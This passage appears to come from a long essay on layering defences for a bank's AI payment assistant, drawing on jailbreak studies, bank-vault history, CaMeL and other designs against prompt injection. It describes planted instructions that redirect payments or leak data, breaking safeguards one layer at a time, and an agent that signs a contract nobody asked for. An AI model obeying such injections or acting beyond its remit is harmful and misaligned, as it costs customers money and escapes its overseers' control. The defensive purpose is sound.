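| Guard classifier | A separate model judges requests and answers | 3% | 19% |
| Altered copies | The model answers several slightly changed copies, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity | 73% | 21% |
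| Early probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Anomaly check | Looks for unusual text with simple statistics | 74% | 24% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Against the search program, the guard classifier looks excellent, letting through only 3% of attacks, while the refusal prompt looks useless. Against the attacking model, the refusal prompt did best, and the guard let through 19%, close to the 22% that succeeded with no safeguard. The attacking model got past the guard more often than the search program did, with a thirtieth as many candidates, so extra searching can't explain its success. The figures for different safeguards come from separate searches, so small differences are unreliable, but the rise from 3% to 19% is far too large to be chance.

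To see whether the same requests were vulnerable behind different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation φ for each pair. They compared it with the correlation between two runs of the search program against the model with no safeguard, a baseline that most such studies lack. Those runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the baseline, a smaller difference than the gap of up to 0.094 between the three estimates of the baseline.

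No pair of safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than the outcomes of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard present. The safeguards still weren't independent, but by one estimate, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, but the guard had stopped nearly everything, so there were few failures to correlate.

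When the safeguards all received the same 800 prompts, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any, which gave the pair a correlation of exactly 1 without showing that they share a serious flaw. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. The likelihood filter does work against some attackers, and it blocked every prompt in a test with a different kind of attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed left the guard out when they tested the assembled system, because almost nothing got past it and no comparison was possible. Based on the separate tests, 47% of attempts should have got past all six remaining safeguards, but 57% did when the search program attacked the six together. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five stopped about 7 percentage points more, instead of the expected 17. None of the four pairs they attacked did better than its stronger member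 alone.

Some safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, so they interact in ways that can't be seen by testing each one separately. The effect also appeared with harmless requests. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused in at least one test of a single safeguard, while the assembled system, with all seven safeguards, refused 83.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. The experiments used two small open models from 2023, one collection of requests and single-turn conversations, and they didn't test prompt injection, which is the payment assistant's main problem. On the other model, Llama 2, which refuses more readily, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and the comparison between pairs became meaningless. Measuring correlation requires failures, so the method is least informative about the strongest safeguards.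 The result for the assembled system did recur on Llama 2, where 6.3% of attempts got past the six safeguards, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The size of this gap may be quite different for a newer model, but the reason to attack the whole system still applies because it follows from how layers interact.

### Ten measures in Antwerp

Over a weekend in February 2003, thieves emptied more than a hundred safe deposit boxes in the vault of the Antwerp World Diamond Centre in Belgium. National Geographic puts the loss at about $100 million, and The Ringer (2025) at $300 million. According to the University of Washington's *How to break into a vault with 10 layers of security* (2009), the vault had ten layers of security, including a combination lock, heat detectors and radar. The thieves didn't drill through the door, which could withstand 12 hours of drilling.

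Their leader, Leonardo Notarbartolo, had rented an office in the building in 2000 by posing as a diamond merchant. According to The Ringer, a more thorough background check would have revealed his criminal record in Italy. Being a tenant gave him a badge, a deposit box and a good reason to visit the vault, and he studied it for more than two years. The owners had planned for a stranger who would encounter each security measure for the first time on the night of the burglary.

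Other assumptions also failed. Cameras covered the building, but nobody watched the live pictures at weekends, and the thieves entered the control room and replaced the recorded tapes with blank ones. The vault door needed a key that was very hard to copy, but staff kept it in a storage room nearby. The outside company monitoring the alarm saw nothing abnormal all weekend because the thieves had interfered with the sensors that would have triggered it.

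The University of Washington post points out that each layer protected the vault, but nothing seemed to protect the layers from tampering. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Story of the World's Largest Diamond Heist* (2009) called them hurdles instead of layers, because the thieves could take them down one at a time. A detector's tested miss rate applies only if the detector is in working order when the intruder reaches it. If he can tamper with it unobserved beforehand, the miss rate may rise close to 100%, and nine other measures don't help if he can do the same to them.

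Investigators aren't sure how the thieves learned the combination. Notarbartolo later claimed that a diamond dealer had organised the theft, but the trade columnist Even-Zohar (2009) called this unsubstantiated in *Gangster Viciously Implicates Antwerp Diamond Dealers*. Whether or not the claim is true, the cameras were unwatched and the tapes were accessible.

The police caught the thieves because a local man who kept watch over a stretch of forest found their rubbish, which included receipts and papers from the diamond district, and reported it. The thieves had no chance to study him beforehand. The University of Washington post suggests a night guard for a similar reason, since a person is harder to rehearse against than a device.

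### Making the attacker's work harder

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a report for FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed that researchers could break a language model's layered safeguards one stage at a time. They recommend giving every refusal the same form and timing, so that attackers can't tell which component produced it. They also advise developers to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, and to test the whole system with attacks designed to get past several layers.

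Hiding which layer refused an attempt can make an attacker's search much longer. Suppose each of three layers has one weakness among 100 possibilities. If the bank reveals which layer refused, a thief can solve them one after another in at most 300 tries. If all refusals look alike, he may have to try all 100³, or one million, combinations. Real weaknesses don't fit this example so neatly, and attackers can learn from other systems. When McKenzie and colleagues could see which layer had refused, 71% of their attacks succeeded. When they developed the attack on one system and used it on another that they couldn't inspect, 33% succeeded. This comparison only roughly measures the value of concealment, because the second test changed more than whether refusals were visible. They had also built the safeguards themselves, from models probably much smaller than those in commercial use.

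The payment assistant could hide whether the scanner or the model had objected by answering "We could not make this payment" after the same interval in both cases. It can't hide as much about later layers. If a €1,900 payment waits for a day before staff cancel it, the thief can tell that it passed the cap check, and the thief always knows when money arrives. The secrecy also hurts honest customers, since someone whose payment to a plumber fails won't know what to correct.

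Limiting attempts works best against attackers who rely on volume. If each try has a 0.3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 3% in ten tries and 95% in 1,000. A limit also slows experts looking for a jailbreak, which gives the bank more time to notice them. But it does little against an attacker who needs few tries, such as the attacking model with its 24 candidates per request.

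The bank also has to decide what to count. A limit of five invoices a day for each customer won't hinder a thief who sends one invoice to each of 1,000 customers. But he needs somewhere to receive the money, so the bank could hold all payments to a new account once its monitor has flagged two of them. He would then have to keep opening accounts. No limit applies if he practises on a public copy of the bank's scanner, which is a good reason to follow the advice to keep production filters separate.

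Failed attempts should also cost the attacker money. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 invoices led to 57 thefts of €1,900, worth €108,300. If each of the 943 failures cost the thief about €115, he would only break even. If better layers cut the number of thefts to three, €6 per failure would be enough to wipe out the profit. So a small penalty can deter a thief who wants a profit, provided the layers already stop most attempts. It won't deter someone who mainly wants to embarrass the bank.

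The bank can penalize only the failed attempts it notices. In 700 of the 1,000 cases, the model ignores the hidden instruction and pays the plumber, so the thief loses nothing unless the bank records these attempts. The monitor and staff stop another 243 payments, and the thief would break even if each of those cost him about €446. Freezing the account meant to receive the money might cost him that much. But a freeze after a false alarm would punish an honest plumber, and suspending the customer who forwarded the invoice would harm the victim.

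The Antwerp tapes are a reason to keep some layers out of the attacker's reach. The assistant already can't change the bank's payment records, and it shouldn't be able to change the cap or the monitor's logs either. The bank should apply the same rule to employees, because one who can add a trusted recipient, dismiss the resulting alarm and delete the log has more power over the layers than Notarbartolo had.

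Even records that nobody can alter may mislead if an attacker can influence what goes into them. A patient thief could do a small, genuine job for the customer and send an honest invoice for €80. Once the customer had paid it, the €2,000 cap for new recipients would not apply to the thief's next invoice, and a monitor that compares account numbers with past payments would find a match. Like Notarbartolo, he would have become a familiar face. The bank could reduce this risk by basing each recipient's cap on the amounts the customer has paid them before, so that one payment of €80 would not allow one of €9,000.

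## Time locks and other limits that ignore the weak part's judgement

A cap tied to past payments would stop the patient thief's €9,000 invoice even if the assistant, the monitor and the customer all thought it was genuine, because the cap depends only on the numbers. Banks began to rely on controls like this in the 1870s, after burglars found it easier to attack the people who could open a lock than the lock itself.

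### The banker as the weak door

By 1867 the combination dial was the standard lock for safes. A burglar testing one combination a minute would have needed 190 years to try them all, according to a 1938 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. Gangs therefore watched a bank to learn which official set the combination, followed him home and broke in after midnight. If threats failed, they might burn his feet with a lamp, and he usually gave in.

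In October 1874 six disguised men came to the home of F.T. Sawyer, cashier of the Souhegan National Bank in Milford, New Hampshire, according to a report from the time reprinted in The Cabinet's *Souhegan National Bank robbery remembered* (2019). The men gagged and handcuffed the household, shut everyone but Sawyer in closets, screwed the doors closed, and drilled air holes. They then put a rope round Sawyer's neck and marched him to the post office, where the bank kept the duplicate keys to its combination lock.

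James Sargent's time lock was a better answer than a stronger lock, which would not have helped because the robbers had a man who could lead them to the keys. A time lock usually has three clocks on the inside of the vault door, and at closing time staff set them for the number of hours until the bank next opens. The first clock to run down frees the bolts, so one stopped clock can't lock the bank out. The drawback is that one fast clock opens the vault early.

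The National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, fitted a time lock on a Tuesday in May 1875. That Friday night, eight masked men broke into the home of its cashier, Frederick Deland. The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington's 49th Regiment volunteers* tells the story from a letter Deland wrote to his uncle within days. The leader left with the bank key, came back an hour later much agitated, and took Deland to the vault. Deland opened the lock, but neither he nor the leader could move the bolts. On the way back to Deland's home, the leader asked why the bank had installed the new lock. Deland told him it was there to stop this kind of robbery, and the leader laughed and admitted that it was "a pretty good thing".

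The time lock protected the bank better than it protected the family. The robbers tied up the Delands, including Frederick's sick father, who died within a month, and took bearer bonds from a desk. Deland wrote that the suffering and loss had fallen on "the wrong parties". Because of the lock, he couldn't open the vault for the robbers, but they found this out only when they got there. The local newspaper had described the lock, but the gang evidently hadn't read about it. Secrecy can protect a layer that an attacker might learn to get round, but a time lock protects more people when burglars know about it, because they then have no reason to go after the cashier.

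### What the related devices cover

Vault makers have added several other devices that people easily confuse with the time lock. Each covers a different failure.

| Device | How it works | Failure it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock | Blocks the bolts until a set hour | Someone with the combination opens the vault at night, willingly or not | Robbery during opening hours |
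| Delay lock | Starts a countdown, usually of less than an hour, each time someone enters the code | Armed robbers force staff to open a safe during the day | Robbers who can afford to wait |
| Dual control | Requires two people, each with part of the access | One employee is dishonest, deceived or under threat | Two employees who collude, or whom robbers hold together |
| Duress code | Starts the delay as usual but also sends a silent alarm | A threatened employee can't openly call for help | An employee who doesn't realise that anything is wrong |
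| Relocker | Locks the door again when an attack damages the main lock | The lock breaks under drilling or blows | Anyone with the correct code |

Unlike the other limits, the duress code relies on the employee's judgement. It helps a cashier held at gunpoint, who knows he needs it, but not one who believes a forged letter. A language model that has followed a hidden instruction has usually been fooled in the same way, so asking the payment assistant to report manipulation would be a poor substitute for a delay.

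### Taking away the power to do harm

A time lock protects the vault by preventing anyone from opening it overnight, so it doesn't matter whom the robbers have deceived or threatened. This protection doesn't depend on telling a robber from a banker, which Deland does badly and the lock can't do at all.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* makes the same point with the example of a bank teller who follows every procedure and still serves a fraudster. Transaction limits and audit flags can catch the mistake because the bank built them into its systems rather than relying on the teller's training. The essay recommends treating AI models the same way, and adds that a browsing agent doesn't need the full powers of a web browser, just as a teller doesn't need the keys to the vault.

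The Mahaiwe bank could instead have appointed a second official to decide whether Deland was acting freely. The gang would then have needed to frighten or fool two men, which is harder but the same kind of task. A second language model that reads the same invoice as the payment assistant is in the same position as that official. In Yang's measurements, a judge and a set of text rules mostly missed different actions, which is some evidence that mixing the two kinds of control is worthwhile.

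A fixed limit also changes what an attacker has to search for. When approval depends on judgement, he can reword the same demand a thousand times, and one version may work. A €2,000 cap blocks a demand for €9,000 however he words it, so he has to change the demand itself. The bank has a reasonable chance of listing the ways to move money, because there are far fewer of them than ways to phrase a request.

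The cap also applies to honest customers. Someone with a genuine €9,000 bill from a kitchen fitter is held to the same limit as the thief, whatever explanation they give.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have a general form of this idea, called the Simplex architecture, for software that is too complicated to verify. Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Crenshaw (2008) sums up the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

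Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates such limits with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list and then check that the result is in order. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. If the list is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The engineers also restrict the fast program to rearranging items, because if it could delete them, an empty list would pass the check.

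An aircraft's controls need a different check, because nobody can verify in flight that each command is the best one. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft, so the monitor rejects any command that might prevent such a recovery and allows the rest. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and the secondary controller uses the 747's older, simpler and well-understood control laws. The 777 should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

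The unverifiable part can also be a person. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from a pump, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Sha gives three conditions for the arrangement to work. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switching software, the simple part must act in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The time lock in Great Barrington met the first condition because its clock was on the inside of the door, where the robbers couldn't reach it. The bank's cap meets it only if the cap is also out of the assistant's reach.

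For the payment assistant, the simple controller could be an ordinary payment form. The software lets the assistant pay known recipients within their usual amounts. For anything else, it opens the form for the customer to fill in. A bank has an advantage over an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, because delaying a payment by a day is nearly always safe.

The bank's safe region is much harder to define than an aircraft's, because physics determines whether an aircraft can recover. No formula determines whether a payment is legitimate, so the bank has to use substitutes such as the amount and the recipient's history. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such methods to language models as an open question, since these models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware.

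Engineers hope to base the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, on the monitor alone. A bank could then replace its language model every few months without repeating the whole argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) acknowledges this appeal but warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions it depends on. The bank's €2,000 cap is fairly clearly independent of the model, since the limit is the same whichever model proposes the payment. Independence would be much less clear for a monitor that the bank had tuned on the old model's mistakes.

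### Least privilege, caps and delays

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The payment assistant needs to read the invoice the customer forwarded and propose a payment. It doesn't need to read other customers' invoices or change the list of known recipients, so it isn't given permission to do either. A hidden instruction may well lead the model to try, but the attempt will fail.

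OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, offers a useful measure of the remaining risk. This is the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision. An assistant that can only draft payments can at worst produce a bad draft, but one that can also send them could pay out the largest total the software allows.

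The guide distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A rule in the payment system can block any transfer above a threshold, while a model that reviews transfers can only flag odd ones for human review. OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone for anything that must never happen automatically. It also recommends putting each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. The model might not follow a €2,000 cap written in the assistant's instructions, but the same cap in the payment software holds even if the model has lost track of those instructions.

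Permissions can expire as well. The bank could issue the assistant a credential that works for only one payment and expires after ten minutes, so a thief who stole it could do little with it the next day. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate steps. A credential may remain valid after staff shut the agent down, and an agent may finish work already under way after they withdraw the credential.

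Delays suit irreversible actions, provided somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. They don't suit disclosing information, because the bank can't usefully make a customer wait 24 hours for an answer.

### Separating instructions from data

A language model can't reliably tell instructions from text it is only meant to read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) therefore proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, its designers must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

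| Design | How it limits the model | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a wrong item picked, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
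| Dual model | One model plans and never reads untrusted text, while another reads it and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, before the removal |

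CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a developed form of the fifth design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs to extract something from an untrusted document, it calls a quarantined model, which can read but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the bank's or company's policies before each action.

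If the customer asks such an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the program will read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and send one payment. The pale type can't add a second payment, because the planning model never sees it. But it may still cause the reading model to extract the thief's account number and an amount of €1,900. Separating the customer's orders from the invoice's text isn't enough here, because the customer has asked for a payment whose details come from the invoice. The bank also needs a policy, for example that the account number must come from its own records or be typed by the customer.

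*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of false instructions, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Without a defense, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separation of the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and adding policies on where data could go reduced it to 23.1%. In CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data, none succeeded. The strict result depended on precise policies, and a complete set is much harder to write for a real company than for a simulation.

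Designers may also be tempted to leave the strict mode off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that systems that track data this way often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine those exceptions most closely.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned the email to the outsider as well.

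The system had no guarantee even though every agent had kept its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that almost any hierarchy of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data has this gap. They propose passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who knows about the gap would target it, as the researchers did.

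Systems complete fewer tasks with this protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss with CaMeL as comparatively modest and find that the loss with their own extension tends to shrink as models become more capable. *ToolFence* (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defenses and found it significantly slower than the lightweight ones, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary choice of tool.

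### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a designer can apply before writing any code. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

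An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access sensitive information and send information out should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The worst attacks need all three abilities in sequence. For example, a hostile email has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have something worth stealing and a way to send it out.

The payment assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' invoices, sees the customer's accounts and moves money. The bank could remove the first by accepting invoices only from approved senders, but this fails if a thief takes over the plumber's email account. Without the second, the assistant would have no accounts to pay from. The third is the obvious one to remove, so the assistant drafts payments and someone else releases them.

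Meta says that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's honest mistakes, or less serious effects of an injection, such as a false statement in the agent's answer. Some popular uses don't fit the rule well, particularly agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions. Meta hopes eventually to have other AI systems supervise these agents, which would again make the defense depend on a second system's judgement.

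### Can good design replace a robust model?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist attack. Training such a model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Other measures are often cheaper. A company can require a credit card to use the model, add hand-written rules, retrain regularly so that an attack soon stops working, or audit a random sample of decisions.

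Part of their case is a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Leaving out the cost of training, a robust model is worth having if the accuracy it gives up is less than

pkA / (1 − p + pk).

In Raff and colleagues' example, the model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. The robust model can then lose only 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. But this limit is very sensitive to k. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is 8.7 points, and if it costs 100 times as much, about 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't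 help recover it.

They also review eight supposedly real-world attacks and find that ordinary security measures would have dealt with most of them. A printed patch on a hat may confuse a face-recognition system, but any guard who sees it will know that the wearer is hiding something. They think a robust model is most valuable when attackers have already stolen the company's data, or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can take apart. Researchers got past Cylance's antivirus product by taking apart a copy of it.

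The argument is strong for models that answer a narrow question, such as whether to approve a loan, because the designer can set a rule for each possible answer. It is much weaker for an open-ended assistant, which is meant to read strangers' text and act on it in ways nobody planned. Restricting its inputs and outputs makes it much less useful. If the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon, there is no later action to cap or delay. Anyone can also take apart an open-weight model at home, just as they can the antivirus product.

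Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees, and they suggest asking which more limited agents can. Companies that use language models don't really face the choice in the cost model, because nobody yet sells a model that resists every injection. Any protection the model lacks has to come from the system's design.

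### The payment assistant after a successful injection

Suppose the hidden instruction has worked and the assistant is now doing what the thief wants. Besides the €2,000 cap and the 24-hour delay for new recipients, the bank has added a second approver, the customer, who has to confirm each new recipient in the bank's app. The app takes the amount, account number and account holder's name from the transfer order and does not use the assistant's description.

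| What the thief asks for | Cap | 24-hour delay | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 to a new account | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed |
| €1,900 to a new account, when the plumber's bill is €240 | Allows it | Stops it only if someone notices | Stops it if she reads the amount |
| Five payments of €1,900 to five new accounts | Allows each one | Stops them only if someone notices | Very likely stops them |
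| The plumber's real bill of €1,900, paid into the thief's account | Allows it | Probably too short | May well approve it |
| The customer's balance, in a reply to the invoice's sender | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The fourth request is the most dangerous of the payments because it looks like what the customer expects. She knows she owes a plumber €1,900, but she probably doesn't know his account number, and he may not complain about the missing money for weeks. Her best chance of noticing the fraud is the account holder's name. Her approval still depends on her judgement, so a thief can deceive her. But involving her means that the assistant can no longer send the money alone, and that the thief has to deceive a person who knows things the assistant doesn't.

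The fifth request shows why payment limits can't replace least privilege. The bank can stop that request by not letting the assistant reply to senders.

The cap would not stop the third request, because each payment is below €2,000, even though together they come to €9,500. If the cap applied to the day's total for all new recipients, a customer could lose at most €2,000 a day to them, even if the model, the monitor and the approver all failed. The bank can calculate this maximum without estimating any probabilities. But the maximum is per customer, so if a thief sends the invoice to 1,000 customers, they could lose up to €2 million in a day. The bank therefore also needs a limit for the assistant across all customers.

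### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

A fixed limit covers only what somebody thought of in advance. The Mahaiwe bank had protected its vault, but the robbers took bonds from Deland's desk. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

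Designers can reduce this problem by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. If the list contains only "pay an approved invoice", the renewal is blocked even if nobody foresaw it. But permitted actions can still combine into something harmful. If the list allows both reading a customer's records and sending an email, the agent can leak the records by emailing them. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations as well as single permissions, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that nobody will test them all. For harms that nobody can describe in advance, the bank still needs layers that use judgement, despite their weaknesses.

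### The override as a new weak door

Strict limits create a demand for exceptions. A customer may need to pay €9,000 today to avoid losing a house purchase, and the bank will want some way to let her. Attackers will then target whatever can lift the limit. The Milford bank kept duplicate keys, presumably so that losing a key would not force it to close, and the robbers went straight for the duplicates. In Northampton, Massachusetts, a travelling salesman for the lock's manufacturer copied the keys to the bank and its vault for a gang. The gang got the combination from the cashier and stole $1.6 million in January 1876.

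Better time locks have spare clocks to avoid the need for an override. A bank that can't avoid an override can at least limit it. For example, two employees might have to approve the €9,000 payment after phoning the customer on a number from the bank's records, and the exception might cover one recipient for one hour. OpenAI similarly prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. The assistant should only tell the customer that the process exists, because if it had a larger role, a hidden instruction could cause it to request the exception too.

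Stopping an action can require less approval than releasing it. Any one employee might be allowed to freeze the assistant's payments, while unfreezing them takes two, because a mistaken freeze delays some customers by a day but a mistaken release may lose them their money.

### What honest customers lose

Limits make a system less useful, and OpenAI warns that people who find controls too restrictive may switch to tools with fewer of them. A customer who can't get the assistant to pay her kitchen fitter might paste her banking password into another agent that will.

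Before it launches the assistant, the bank can estimate how many genuine payments the cap will block. If 4% of genuine payments go to new recipients, and a tenth of those are above €2,000, the cap will block four genuine payments in every thousand. The bank can then use its own records to test higher and lower caps. It has no comparable way to predict how often a second language model would obstruct honest customers, since that depends on how the model reads each invoice. The estimate is easy because a payment assistant does one thing. An assistant that is supposed to do anything its user asks has no list of normal actions to count, and any limit strict enough to protect the user will block some of the tasks the user wanted it for.

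## Insurance: paying for the loss that gets through

In the earlier calculation, the bank's limits still let through 57 thefts a year of €1,900 each, or €108,300 in all. If the bank refunds its customers and its insurer refunds the bank, the number of thefts and the amount stolen stay the same. The insurer bears the loss and spreads it over everyone who pays premiums.

Insurance isn't worth buying for a loss this regular. An insurer that expects €108,300 in claims will charge more than that to cover its own costs and make a profit. The FDIC's *Fidelity and Other Indemnity Protection*, a manual for bank examiners, advises against insuring losses that are fairly predictable and not severe, and against keeping a risk of catastrophic loss if the bank can avoid it. On this advice, the bank should pay for the 57 thefts itself and insure against a thief sending his invoice to 1,000 customers and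 taking €2 million.

### Theft and bank failure

Two kinds of insurance protect money in an American bank, and people often confuse them.

| | Bankers' blanket bond | Deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it pays | The bank | The bank's depositors |
| What it pays for | Robbery, burglary, dishonest staff and certain other losses | The failure of the bank |
| Limit | One for each loss and one for the total, both set in the bond | $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each type of account ownership |

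After a robbery, the bank claims on its bond. The FDIC's *Insured or Not Insured?* explains that customers should not lose money in the robbery, though the bank may. Deposit insurance doesn't cover robbery losses or the contents of safe deposit boxes, so customers who want those contents insured usually have to arrange it themselves.

The blanket bond covers less than its name suggests. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reports that the standard form became the "financial institution bond" in 1986, partly because people often misunderstood the word "blanket". If the bond pays up to $500,000 for one loss and $1 million in total, two full claims exhaust it, and the bank gets no refund for the remaining months. The bond also ends when a receiver takes over a failed bank. The FDIC then can't claim for any theft the bank had not discovered before it closed, even if that theft caused the failure.

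It isn't clear that such a bond would pay for the tampered invoice. The standard form covers theft by deceit only if the thief is on the premises. Banks can add cover for fraudulent data entered into their computers, which might include an instruction in pale type. But the FDIC's manual dates from 2004, and the wording it describes wasn't written with language models in mind. The law firm Miller Nash's *Scam Likely* warns that these policies typically require very specific steps to verify a transaction. A bank whose assistant skipped one of those steps might have no cover.

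### Safe grades and premiums

Insurance can still prevent thefts indirectly, because insurers can make cover depend on the other layers. According to the manufacturer Chubbsafes, a safe's contents can be insured at their correct value only if the safe has the appropriate grade. *Burglary Ratings*, a guideline from the dealer Safe and Vault Store, suggests typical limits for the contents of a TL-15 safe, which resists tools for 15 minutes, of $100,000 without an alarm and $200,000 with one. For a TL-30 safe, the limits are $195,000 and $375,000. Adding an alarm to a TL-15 safe therefore raises the limit about as much as buying a TL-30 instead, which makes sense if delay is useful only after detection.

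Insurers also helped to create the tests behind these grades. William Merrill worked on electrical safety at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, and the following year he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station. UL's *Our History* records that he had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional organisations of fire insurers. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, which later set the standard for vault doors. According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, direct support from insurers ended after 22 years, when manufacturers' testing fees could cover the laboratory's running costs, and Merrill then set up a council for burglary protection. The laboratory now earned its income from the companies whose products it judged, but it still had a reason to be strict, because a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a grade that insurers don't trust.

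The savings from a lower insurance premium can cover the cost of a better vault door. Suppose a bank insures €1 million in its vault, and the insurer sets the premium 40% above the loss it expects.

| | Ordinary door | Better door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful burglary each year | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss each year | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| Premium | €14,000 | €5,600 |

The better door saves €8,400 a year in premiums. If it costs €50,000 more than the ordinary one, it pays for itself in about six years. A single bank would probably never learn this from its own burglaries, since it expects only one a century even with the ordinary door. An insurer can compare thousands of vaults. But the saving depends on the insurer passing on the whole reduction in risk. If the insurer took only 20% off the old premium, the door would take almost 18 years to pay for itself. If it charged the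 same for both doors, the premium would give the bank no reason to buy the better one.

### Taking less care

Insured people may take less care because someone else will pay for the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the bank could spend €30,000 a year to halve the failure rates of its monitor and its staff, from 10% to 5% each. Together they would miss about 9.8% of fraudulent payments instead of 19%. Thefts would fall from 57 a year to about 29, and refunds would fall by about €53,000, so an uninsured bank would spend the money. If a policy refunded every theft for a fixed premium, the bank would save nothing by improving, at least until the insurer noticed its claims and raised the premium.

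A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, can restore the incentive if it is large enough. If the bank pays the first €500 of each theft, the improvement saves it only about €14,000 and still isn't worth buying. If it pays the first €1,500, the improvement saves about €42,000.

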